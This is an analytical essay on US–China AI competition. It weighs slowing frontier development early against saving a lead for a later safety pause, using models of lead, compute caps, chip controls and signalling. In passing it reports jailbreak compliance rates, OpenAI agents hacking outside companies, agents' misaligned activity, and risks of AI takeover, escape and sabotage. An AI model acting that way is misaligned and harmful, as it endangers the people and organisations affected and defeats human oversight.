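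Anthropic's paper argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, competitive pressure will lead companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. The paper also presents evidence that Chinese companies are less careful. By 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations. When tested with a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the premise that a less careful rival might win the race. They don't show that a narrow gap caused the carelessness, or that American companies would use a wider gap to be more careful.

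Anthropic also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. That fits poorly with saving a lead for one decisive pause, because there may be no obvious moment to use it.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. But that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and it applies to races where nobody can see who is ahead, whereas the rough order of today's competitors is public.

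Ding's objection about timing is stronger. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic expected it in 2028. Ding's research found that earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a lead in 2028 matters less, and the long-term drawbacks of chip controls, such as a faster build-up of China's own chip industry, matter more.

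This objection is stronger against claims about military and economic power than against claims about losing control, because a misaligned system could do great damage before armies or most businesses had adopted it. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into outside companies before anyone had adopted the agents.

### Would the leader really stop?

Time kept for a later pause helps only if the leader actually pauses. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises two researchers' advice to a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead. They assume its leaders are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Even so, they expect those leaders to lean towards proceeding, and to accept a large risk of takeover for a better chance of winning. They think companies will in practice develop more capable systems too quickly and go past the points where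 they should stop.

Amodei offers some evidence on the other side, saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed, since the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed his plan. Past sacrifices are only weak evidence that the company would pause, because pausing near the dangerous level could require a far larger sacrifice.

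Rivals inside the coalition make pausing harder. If the leading American company is eight months ahead of the best Chinese company but only one month ahead of the next American one, it can pause for more than a month without losing its lead only if an agreement or a law makes the American companies pause together.

The safety-margin argument therefore counts against slowing down too early, but not against a partial agreement. A coalition that wanted to save its lead could agree now to pause when its models reach a specified level of capability. Members would then have to recognise and admit that they had reached that level, when they had the most to lose by stopping. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sees no way to avoid contested judgments about when to block a model, given the current state of risk assessment. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project,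 which prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research.

A developer may not need to be ahead to do useful safety work. The roadmap describes a leader that pauses, lets a rival overtake it, puts all its resources into safety research and gives the results to whoever wins. It calls this "self immolation" and says that chief executives are unlikely to accept it and that the winner might not apply the results.

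### Would the lead still be there?

A coalition that saves its lead for a later pause also has to protect it. Anthropic describes several ways Chinese companies have kept up. US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Other companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation.

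Anthropic nevertheless thinks the lead could grow. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing power is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI that helps with research strengthens the effect. If that is right, giving up a month of progress now might eventually shorten the lead by more than a month.

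A single theft of the leading models could wipe out the lead. If the chance of such a theft is 3% each month, the lead has only a 58% chance of surviving for 18 months. Keeping research secret helps protect a lead. But if safety findings also reveal how to build better models, secrecy may mean withholding them, even though they would have made outsiders more careful.

### Is a later month worth more?

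Amodei's objection to slowing down in 2023 depends on later months being more useful for alignment research. He writes that studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* goes further and argues that a company with a lead of a few months should normally pause when its AI is capable enough, if it were also aligned, to take over AI research and safety work from people. By then AI could do much of the safety work, and researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. If AI helpers tripled what safety researchers achieve in a month, a month of safety research now would achieve a third as much as a month then.

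The value of extra time would probably fall again as the pause went on, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first. A few months at the right moment might bring much of the benefit, so a coalition with a long lead could use some of that lead earlier. The roadmap allows for this, although it considers a company unlikely to have that much time.

There are also reasons to slow down before AI speeds up its own development, a process Amodei thinks began around the summer of 2026. If research ran at five times its normal speed, developers would make ten weeks' worth of progress during a two-week argument about whether to stop. Lawmaking, inspections and public debate would not speed up as much, and neither would some safety work, because people would still have to understand and check what the AI had done.

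Getting to the later pause is dangerous too. The roadmap suggests that a company might have to stop early if it could no longer control more capable systems, but it generally favors accepting some risk of losing control on the way to have more time at the end.

An early pause could make a later one less likely. If it brought no visible benefit, governments and voters might be less willing to try again. Developers might also make a sudden jump when the pause ended. If compute kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a one-year pause would leave them with four times as much compute as when it began.

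A simple condition combines several of these considerations. Let *v* be the value of an early month of safety work relative to a late one. Let *s* be the chance that saved lead survives and that the leader then uses it. Finally, let *f* be the fraction of a month by which the outsider slows down for each month of early restraint. That restraint costs 1 − *f* months of lead, which would otherwise be worth (1 − *f*)*s* months of late safety work. Slowing down now is better if

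*v* > (1 − *f*)*s*.

The table assumes that an early month is worth a third of a late one (*v* = 0.33) and that a late pause would not slow the outsider.

| Prospects for the saved lead | Outsider's response to early restraint | Late months lost per month of early restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to survive and be used | None | 1.00 | Save the lead |
| Certain to survive and be used | Slows by half a month | 0.50 | Save the lead |
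| 58% chance of surviving, then an even chance of use | None | 0.29 | Slow down now |
| 58% chance of surviving, then an even chance of use | Slows by half a month | 0.14 | Slow down now |

Even if a month of pause is three times as valuable late in development as early on, saving the lead for a later pause makes sense only if the coalition can protect that lead and trust its members to pause when the time comes.

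The outsider's response matters most when the outsider relies on leaked models and methods. The roadmap suggests that early slowing would then be "basically free", provided the American companies coordinate among themselves, and that these companies might simply match the speed at which China would otherwise progress. But a late pause would also leave the outsider with less to copy, so copying is a reason to slow down early only if the outsider depends on it more now than it will later.

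If better security stops the leaks, the outsider progresses more slowly, but its progress also depends less on the coalition's pace. Each month of restraint then shrinks the coalition's lead more than it would if the leaks continued.

### Six months or thirty

How much the timing matters also depends on how much extra work the dangerous systems need. Take the eight-month lead from the opening example, and suppose again that an early month is worth a third of a late one. Suppose also that the outsider keeps its speed and that the coalition reliably uses whatever lead it saves.

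| Lead spent early | Lead spent late | Safety work, in late months | If the systems need 6 months | If they need 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | Enough | 22 short |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | Just enough | 24 short |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 short | 26 short |
| 8 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 short | 27.3 short |

If the systems need six months of work, the coalition can finish it only if early restraint uses up no more than three months of the lead. Using six months early, as the American companies do in the opening example, leaves too little time at the end. If the systems need thirty months, the lead is too short however the coalition divides it.

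A pause also can't safely use the whole lead. The roadmap proposes keeping some in reserve, since the leader still has to deal with its competitors when it resumes. The leader could share a safety method that takes few enough resources for them to adopt, stay ahead of them, or stop them through regulation or sabotage. Otherwise an outsider's unsafe system remains a danger, as it does in one version of Gan's model.

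Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Anthropic thinks the US leads by at least "several months" and hopes to secure a lead of about a year or two by 2028. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on chip controls or on coordination with China.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Even with AI speeding up their work, he does not expect researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, another member of the group, suggested spreading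 development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Nobody has measured how much time the work would take, so Amodei and Lifland are both relying on judgment. They also use different standards. Amodei is talking about a large reduction in risk, while Lifland wants high confidence that the system is safe.

Even a lead far too short to give high confidence may be worth saving if each month of safety work helps a little. At the rate Gan assumes for safety research, eight late months would cut later hazard to about 51% of what it would have been, compared with about 80% for eight early months that are each worth a third as much.

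If the work instead succeeds only once it is complete, the need for thirty months makes an international agreement much more important than the lead. Suppose that:

- there is a 10% chance of an agreement that gives everyone thirty months;
- early restraint would raise that chance but use up the whole lead;
- without an agreement, a coalition that kept its lead would have enough time only if six months were sufficient and it managed to protect and use them.

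If *p* is the chance that six months are sufficient, the coalition that keeps its lead gets enough time with probability

0.1 + 0.9*ps*.

With *p* and *s* both at 50%, early restraint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to more than 32.5%. If the coalition thinks there is only a 10% chance that six months would be enough, the threshold falls to 14.5%. People who expect the work to take many years can therefore reasonably risk the lead for a modest improvement in the chance of a deal, but those who expect it to take six months should not.

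### Going as slowly as possible without losing

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranked plans in 2025 by how much lead the people in charge would be willing to spend. Later work by the AI Futures Project and the roadmap's researchers uses the same letters:

| Plan | What happens | Where the extra time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | The agreement, which gains ten years in *AI 2040* |
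| B | The US slows down as far as it can without losing, and acts to slow China | The American lead, plus any delay it imposes on China |
| C | A responsible company one to 12 months ahead slows down | Most of the company's lead |
| D | The leading company keeps building more capable systems, and its safety team cannot stop it | Little or none |

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* expresses little confidence in the advice for Plan C. It says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, because a few months of lead provide too little time, and it presents the advice as the best use of limited resources.

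Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Plan B is his fallback if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. The US would then resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

To arrive just ahead of the Chinese companies in month 26 of the opening example, the Americans could work at about 69% of full speed throughout. They could also work at full speed until month 18 and then pause for almost eight months. Both schedules use the same amount of lead, but they respond differently to mistakes. Suppose the Chinese companies unexpectedly reach the dangerous level in month 22:

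- Companies that hurried first have already had four months to study their own dangerous system.
- Companies that slowed down evenly have done only about 15 of their 18 months of work. Even at full speed from then on, they arrive almost three months after the Chinese companies.

Hurrying first therefore gives more protection against a misjudged lead. But the American companies must then hold a dangerous system for months, during which it could escape their control or someone could steal it. They also have less time to improve their security and safety methods before they build it. Moving slowly from the start is better if the Americans know well how far along the Chinese companies are and do not trust themselves to stop later.

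Under Lifland's order of steps, the US would pause first and then negotiate. If the talks took six months while China continued at full speed, the US would begin Plan B with a lead of two months instead of eight. China could also prolong the talks to catch up. The US could limit this loss by setting a deadline for the talks, or make up for it by slowing China, for instance with tighter chip controls. But Ding warns in ChinAI that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if an agreement depended on monitoring devices built into the chips.

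## How many months of lead a given restraint costs

The eight-month lead in the opening example was invented. People who try to measure the real lead compare the models each side has released, the models it has in its laboratories, or the compute it owns. In late 2026, most test-based estimates put the American lead over China at about six to eight months in released models. The lead is probably longer in internal models, and the United States has five to ten times as much compute. A restraint can use up one of these leads without affecting another.

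### Released models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The gap was close to that average this autumn. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) pointed out that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded six months earlier, on 23 April.

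The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the model solves the task with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 scored level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it looked level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included two that are not fully public, so its figure is harder to inflate. The gap also varies by task. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics contest, but on a test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored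 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". In March 2026, Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese model by 2.7% on Arena score (Business Today, 2026), which rises when people prefer a model's answers to a competitor's. In May 2023, the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026).

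A percentage of an Arena score means little, because only the difference between two scores has a fixed meaning. If the top model has 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer its answers 56% of the time. With a lead of 300 points, they would prefer them 85% of the time. So the American advantage has become small in the conversations people judge. Arena scores don't show how far apart the models are on long software or research tasks, which matter more for building the next model.

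The same disagreement came back in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's front-end coding tests. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, the best American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

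Opinion had shifted again by late November, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Even on a single index, a lead can be measured in months in two ways that give different answers. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. It also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes about seven months. The four-month figure is how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. The seven-month figure is more useful to a coalition that is thinking of stopping, because it estimates how long the followers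 would need to reach the leaders' present level.

### Models in the laboratory

Release dates understate the lead of a company that holds its models back. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had matched an Anthropic model released two months earlier. Another replied that Anthropic was already using a much better model, Mythos, internally, and put the true gap at about six months.

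According to the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, Anthropic finished training Mythos in January, began using it internally in February and released a preview in April. In August the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 had slightly beaten a Mythos model on one test of finding security flaws, though it was well behind at turning flaws into attacks. If GLM-5.3 had equalled the first Mythos in everything, the gap would have been four months counting from the preview's release, or seven counting from the end of training. Chinese companies also finish their models before releasing them, but Noahpinion says Z.ai probably had far fewer security concerns to delay its release.

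A rule that delays only releases therefore does not slow the coalition's internal research. It may help preserve the coalition's internal lead, since outsiders have to wait longer to copy the new models. A cap on research slows that work at once, but the public rankings change only months later, when the delayed models would have come out. A government that relied on those rankings would be late to notice that the lead had shrunk.

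### Compute

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country's compute matters more than how its models rank, because compute limits how many AI workers it can run. It puts US capacity at about ten times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, gives a ratio of nine to one.

The AI Futures Project has a lower estimate. It estimates that China has about 15% of the world's AI compute and that countries other than the US and China have 10%, which leaves 75% for the US, five times China's share. It also cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought about 6.4 times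 as much compute as Chinese companies.

A lead in compute can also be expressed in months. A ninefold advantage is a little over three doublings, so if compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, China has as much now as the US had 19 months ago. This doesn't mean that Chinese models are 19 months behind, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

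### A simple account of the loss

Suppose the leader works at a fraction *x* of full speed for *T* months. Suppose also that a share *c* of the outsider's progress depends on copying or learning from the leader, and slows down when the leader does. If both would otherwise move at the same speed, the outsider now moves at 1 − *c* + *cx*, and the lead shrinks by

*T*(1 − *x*)(1 − *c*).

These examples are illustrations, not forecasts. A leader that works at half speed for 12 months loses six months of lead if the outsider is unaffected, and three if half of the outsider's progress depends on the leader (*c* = 0.5). In the opening example, the American companies work at three-quarters speed, spreading 18 months of work over 24. If *c* is 0.5, they would finish five months ahead of the Chinese companies instead of two.

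Abu Baker argues that the US can accept losing a month or so of its lead, and that the first phase of a slowdown therefore needs no agreement with China, only coordination among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The formula assumes that copying slows as soon as the leader does. But an outsider several months behind still has papers, released models and perhaps stolen methods to work through. Gan's model accounts for this backlog by having the outsider close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. For example, suppose the lead holds steady at eight months when the leader works at full speed, and half of the outsider's progress comes from copying. If the leader then works at half speed for a year, the lead falls to 3.8 months, a loss of 4.2 months rather than the three months given by the formula.

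In this version, the lead also grows back to 6.0 months after another year at full speed, because a closer follower has less to copy. Much of the loss is therefore temporary, but it still matters if the dangerous systems arrive while the lead is at its smallest.

### How much do outsiders depend on the leader?

Nobody has measured *c* directly, but the steadiness of the gap is indirect evidence about it. If an American company's compute makes its research 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese counterpart working alone would move at 53% of its speed and fall about 17 months further behind over three years. Since 2023, though, the gap has stayed around seven months. Nearly half of the Chinese companies' progress must therefore come from something other than their own research, and learning from the leader is the obvious candidate.

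This inference is rough. The compute ratio has changed since 2023, Parrack's 1.9 is an estimate, and Chinese companies may get more out of each chip. In written testimony to the House committee on China, Kyle Chan described Chinese laboratories' push for quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Moonshot built one of its models to run in a lower-precision format. American laboratories and chipmakers work on the same techniques, and the Chinese companies publish many of their models, so each side can learn from the other.

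A slowdown would affect distillation more directly than other forms of copying, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts the resulting slowdown in China among the benefits of domestic pacing. Kimi K3's results are consistent with heavy distillation. It did well in areas where American models answer freely, but badly at writing exploits, which the public versions of those models have safeguards against. The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible reason for the cyber gap, but Moonshot may just have trained its model less on hacking.

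The recent crackdown on distillation could provide better evidence. If Chinese models fall further behind because of it, *c* must be large. But chip controls were tightened at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

Researchers who leave an American laboratory also take what they learned there with them, and a slowdown would do little to stop that. Noahpinion warns that the Trump administration could squander the American lead by pushing Chinese AI researchers out of the country.

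### Capping research while deployment goes on

Parrack assumes that pacing AI development would make it safer and asks only whether the US can do so and stay ahead. The proposal is to cap the compute that companies use for research and development while they continue to deploy AI. Parrack thinks the US can stay ahead under such a cap because its main advantage is in compute, where it leads by several years, rather than in research, where it leads by a few months.

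Part of the argument is that rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. Avoiding them would help the coalition only if they slow the leading company, because a delay at OpenAI does not slow Anthropic or Google.

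An American company with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese rival could match the rival's research speed with 29% of its compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as the rival, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how such a cap might change the way a company divides its compute. In their example, the share spent on making models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Research on other subjects, such as safety, grows from 4% to 11%. The company can therefore sell more use of its existing models while it develops the next one more slowly.

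They also consider a stricter cap that would reduce the American company's research share from 64% to 15%. On Parrack's figures, this would cut its research speed to about 48% of what it was. A Chinese rival with the same 64% share and no one to copy would work at 53% of that original speed, so the American company would fall behind very slowly. The two would work at the same speed under a cap of about 18%.

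The table combines these numbers for a lead that starts at eight months. It assumes that, at full speed, copying exactly makes up for the Chinese company's shortage of compute, so the gap stays constant in the first two rows.

| Copying by the outsider | Lead after a year at full speed | Lead after a year with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at its present rate | 8 months | 1.7 months |
| Slows down with the leader | 8 months | 4.7 months |
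| Stops because of better security | 13.7 months | 7.4 months |

Without better security, the cap shortens the coalition's lead by between three and six months in a year. If the coalition can stop the copying, it ends the year with almost the same lead it began with. The same security without a cap would have increased the lead to almost 14 months, so if we expect the US to secure its laboratories anyway, the full 6.3-month difference is due to the cap.

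Parrack adds that American companies are not on track to protect their models against theft by a determined state. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security. This only helps if they use the time that way, so an agreement to slow down could require it.

As a fallback, Parrack argues that the US could deploy more AI than China even if Chinese models reached parity. It could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China fielded. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. If three American companies each matched it separately, the US would have about 15 times as much.

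Four objections deserve an answer, and Parrack raises three of them:

- **China might pool its compute.** A single national programme with all of China's compute would have more than any American company that owns less than a ninth of the American total. The coalition could respond by pooling its own research, but then it would have to keep the combined programme within the agreed limits.
- **Export controls might fail.** The nine-to-one ratio depends on them, and a research cap calculated from an outdated ratio would be too strict.
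- **The US might lose its lead by accident.** This is a serious risk when estimates of the lead range from a few weeks to nine months. A cap is easier to adjust than many other limits, because the company still has the chips and can return them to research. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government regularly measure capabilities and change the limits in response.
- **Numbers may not make up for quality.** Noahpinion raises the possibility that whoever has the best models could hack anyone who defends with weaker ones. Nine times as many defenders would then be enough at parity, as Parrack assumes, but perhaps not if the Chinese models were better.

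The last objection limits the scope of Parrack's argument. A coalition with a compute advantage can accept losing part of its research lead, and perhaps all of it, but the advantage protects it much less if it has fallen behind.

### What particular rules would cost

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several rules would delay American companies. Its model of the automation of AI research tracks two milestones. The earlier is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The later is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

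A *waiting period* requires a company to wait after developing a significantly better model before it uses that model to build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and has committed Anthropic to an experimental 14-day waiting period. Lifland reports the modelled delays for both lengths, and for a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model. Larsen and Dean give a rough estimate for the 15% cap. All the waiting-period figures are medians of wide distributions.

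| Rule | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. Researchers would keep working during those six weeks, so the company would lose little progress toward its next AI system. A cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

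If outsiders kept their speed, each month of delay would shorten the lead by a month. A coalition that began eight months ahead and adopted the longer waiting period would lead by about six months at the first milestone and three to four and a half at the second. If half of the outsiders' progress depended on the coalition, those leads would be about seven and six months. The 15% cap would eliminate the eight-month lead if outsiders kept their speed, and would reduce it to about two months if half of their progress depended on the coalition.

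These estimates assume more restraint than a company might practice. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that a company waits after every small improvement from January 2027 onwards. A company that had to wait only after major releases would lose less time, and one that could divide a major improvement into many small ones might lose almost none. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer gap, of perhaps nine months, between when a model finishes training and when companies can use it.

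A waiting period also slows the coalition only a little while people do most of the research, but much more once AI does it. Most of the loss in lead therefore comes just as the coalition's systems become dangerous. The same pattern made a similar rule backfire in Gan's two-country model. A research cap that starts early spreads the loss more evenly.

### Holding the gap with chip controls

A coalition can also keep its lead by slowing the outsider. The AI Futures Project estimates that controls currently make Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute, so the same money buys them 37% less. Under the near-square-root rule, that slows their own research by about a fifth.

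If the coalition slowed to half speed, China's research would also have to slow by half to keep the gap constant. For that, China's compute would have to fall to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Controls on sales can't remove chips that China already has, so if its compute would otherwise double every six months, even a complete stop to new chips would take a year to have that effect. To keep the gap constant from the first month, the coalition would need to tighten the controls about a year before it slowed down.

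A complete stop is also unrealistic. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Better security looks more promising. In the table above, ending the copying protects the lead nearly as much as cutting the outsider's compute by three quarters, and it doesn't depend on customs officers in other countries. But copying is very hard to end completely, because customers who buy access to a model can collect its answers.

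Critics argue that the controls encourage China to build the industry that will eventually make the controls useless. The Wilson Center's *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race* points to Huawei, which survived years of American sanctions and won smartphone customers from Apple with a new chip of its own. The controls have also changed what Chinese companies build. These companies responded to the shortage of high-end chips with dozens of open models based on "good enough" technology, according to DW, and efficient methods will remain useful to them when they have more chips.

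The AI Futures Project expects China's share of the world's compute to stay about the same through 2027, even with growing domestic production and continued smuggling. It adds that Chinese companies would get less for their money if tighter controls pushed them towards domestic chips. Stewart also cites Epoch AI's finding that China is more exposed than the US to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

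Both sides can be right about different periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tighter controls halve China's compute at once but cause it to grow 20% faster each year than it otherwise would. China would have less compute than it would have had without them for almost four years, and more after that. The controls would therefore help a coalition keep its lead through a slowdown of a year or two. If the coalition hoped to spread development over a decade, as in *AI 2040*, they would help China for more than half of that time.

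## Whether restraint by the leader calms its rivals

A coalition that slows down loses months of its lead. Some supporters of restraint think that slowing down also makes rivals fear the coalition's victory less, so they push less hard. A smaller lead might then be enough.

Restraint by the leader could affect its rivals in several ways, which need not occur together. Rivals might have less to fear from the winner, take the danger of AI more seriously, or learn that they had overestimated what the leader was doing. They might also slow down because the leader has invited them to.

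### Less fear of what the winner would do

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and the first state ends up no safer. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Advanced AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds security flaws is as useful for breaking into a network as for protecting one, and whoever has it first may gain a large advantage.

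Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure governments that fear this advantage. Those governments fear what the paper calls "trampling", the use of superior AI to threaten another country's survival. That fear could lead a rival to attack first, or to develop AI more recklessly to keep up. By restraint, Patell and Guest mean a commitment about how the US would use powerful AI, not slower development, but their account of the fear applies to both.

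A rival has reason to fear being trampled if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, the US is on track to get one, and the US would use it to trample rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it. The overall chance is 15%. If an American slowdown halves the 60%, it falls to 7.5%, even though Beijing's opinion of American intentions has not changed.

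A slowdown can calm a rival that still distrusts the leader, because it makes the leader less likely to win. But it also gives the rival a better chance of winning. A government that races out of fear would ease off, while one that races for supremacy might speed up.

A rival's reaction also depends on whose restraint it thinks it is seeing. Patell and Guest quote research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If Beijing still thinks this way, it will judge a slowdown by American companies together with whatever Washington is doing at the time.

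### What only a benign leader would do

Persuading a rival that the leader means no harm is harder, because a hostile leader would say the same things. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Each of two states either wants only to be secure or would exploit the other if it could, and neither knows which kind the other is. They deal with each other twice, and cooperating the first time is risky. That cooperation reassures the other state only if the risk would deter a hostile state but not a peaceful one.

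A small example, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, shows why the amount of restraint matters. In it, an outsider thinks a leader with an eight-month lead is equally likely to be benign or hostile.

| | Benign leader | Hostile leader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving up a month of lead | 2 | 5 |
| Value of being trusted | 10 | 15 |
| Most it would give up to be trusted | 5 months | 3 months |

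A hostile leader loses more from a month's delay than a benign one does, because it has plans to use its superiority. It also gains more from being trusted, since it could exploit a rival that has relaxed.

A hostile leader would give a speech about peaceful intentions as readily as a benign one, since neither gives up anything by doing so. The outsider therefore learns nothing from the speech and still thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is hostile. It also learns nothing if the leader gives up one month of its lead, because a hostile leader would do the same. If the leader gives up four months, the outsider can be sure it is benign, because a hostile leader would give up at most three.

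This method fails if trust is valuable enough to a hostile leader. If it were worth 30, a hostile leader would give up as much as six months, more than a benign one would. Patell and Guest think decisive AI could create this situation, which they call the *power shift problem*, because an aggressive state might give up a lot now and wait until it was strong enough to break its word. Governments also change, and power may change the people who hold it. Beijing can't learn much from a signal sent in 2026 about who will be president when the advantage arrives.

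Even a convincing signal can require the leader to give up too much of its lead. Suppose the outsider's enmity would be 1 toward a hostile leader and 0.4 toward a benign one, and it thinks the two equally likely, so its enmity starts at 0.7. A signal that removes all doubt lowers enmity to 0.4, a fall of 43%. In the 2013 model, giving up capability is worthwhile only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead, so the leader could give up at most about 3.4 of its eight months. But it has to give up more than three to be believed, so the workable range is less than half a month.

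A coalition would do better with signals that don't reduce its lead but that a hostile leader would find hard to send. Patell and Guest discuss public commitments that would damage a government's reputation if it broke them, though they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. They also propose *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the US to trample anyone. These address the power shift problem directly, because they remove the option instead of penalizing it. But the mechanisms that might work best depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet.

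### Evidence that the danger is real

A slowdown is better evidence of what the leader believes about AI than of how it intends to use AI. Even a leader that wanted to dominate the world would slow down if it thought its systems might escape its control, because it would suffer too. A leader that considered the danger small would not give up months of progress and revenue. So even an outsider that distrusts the leader can treat a slowdown that gives up this much as evidence that the leader takes the danger seriously.

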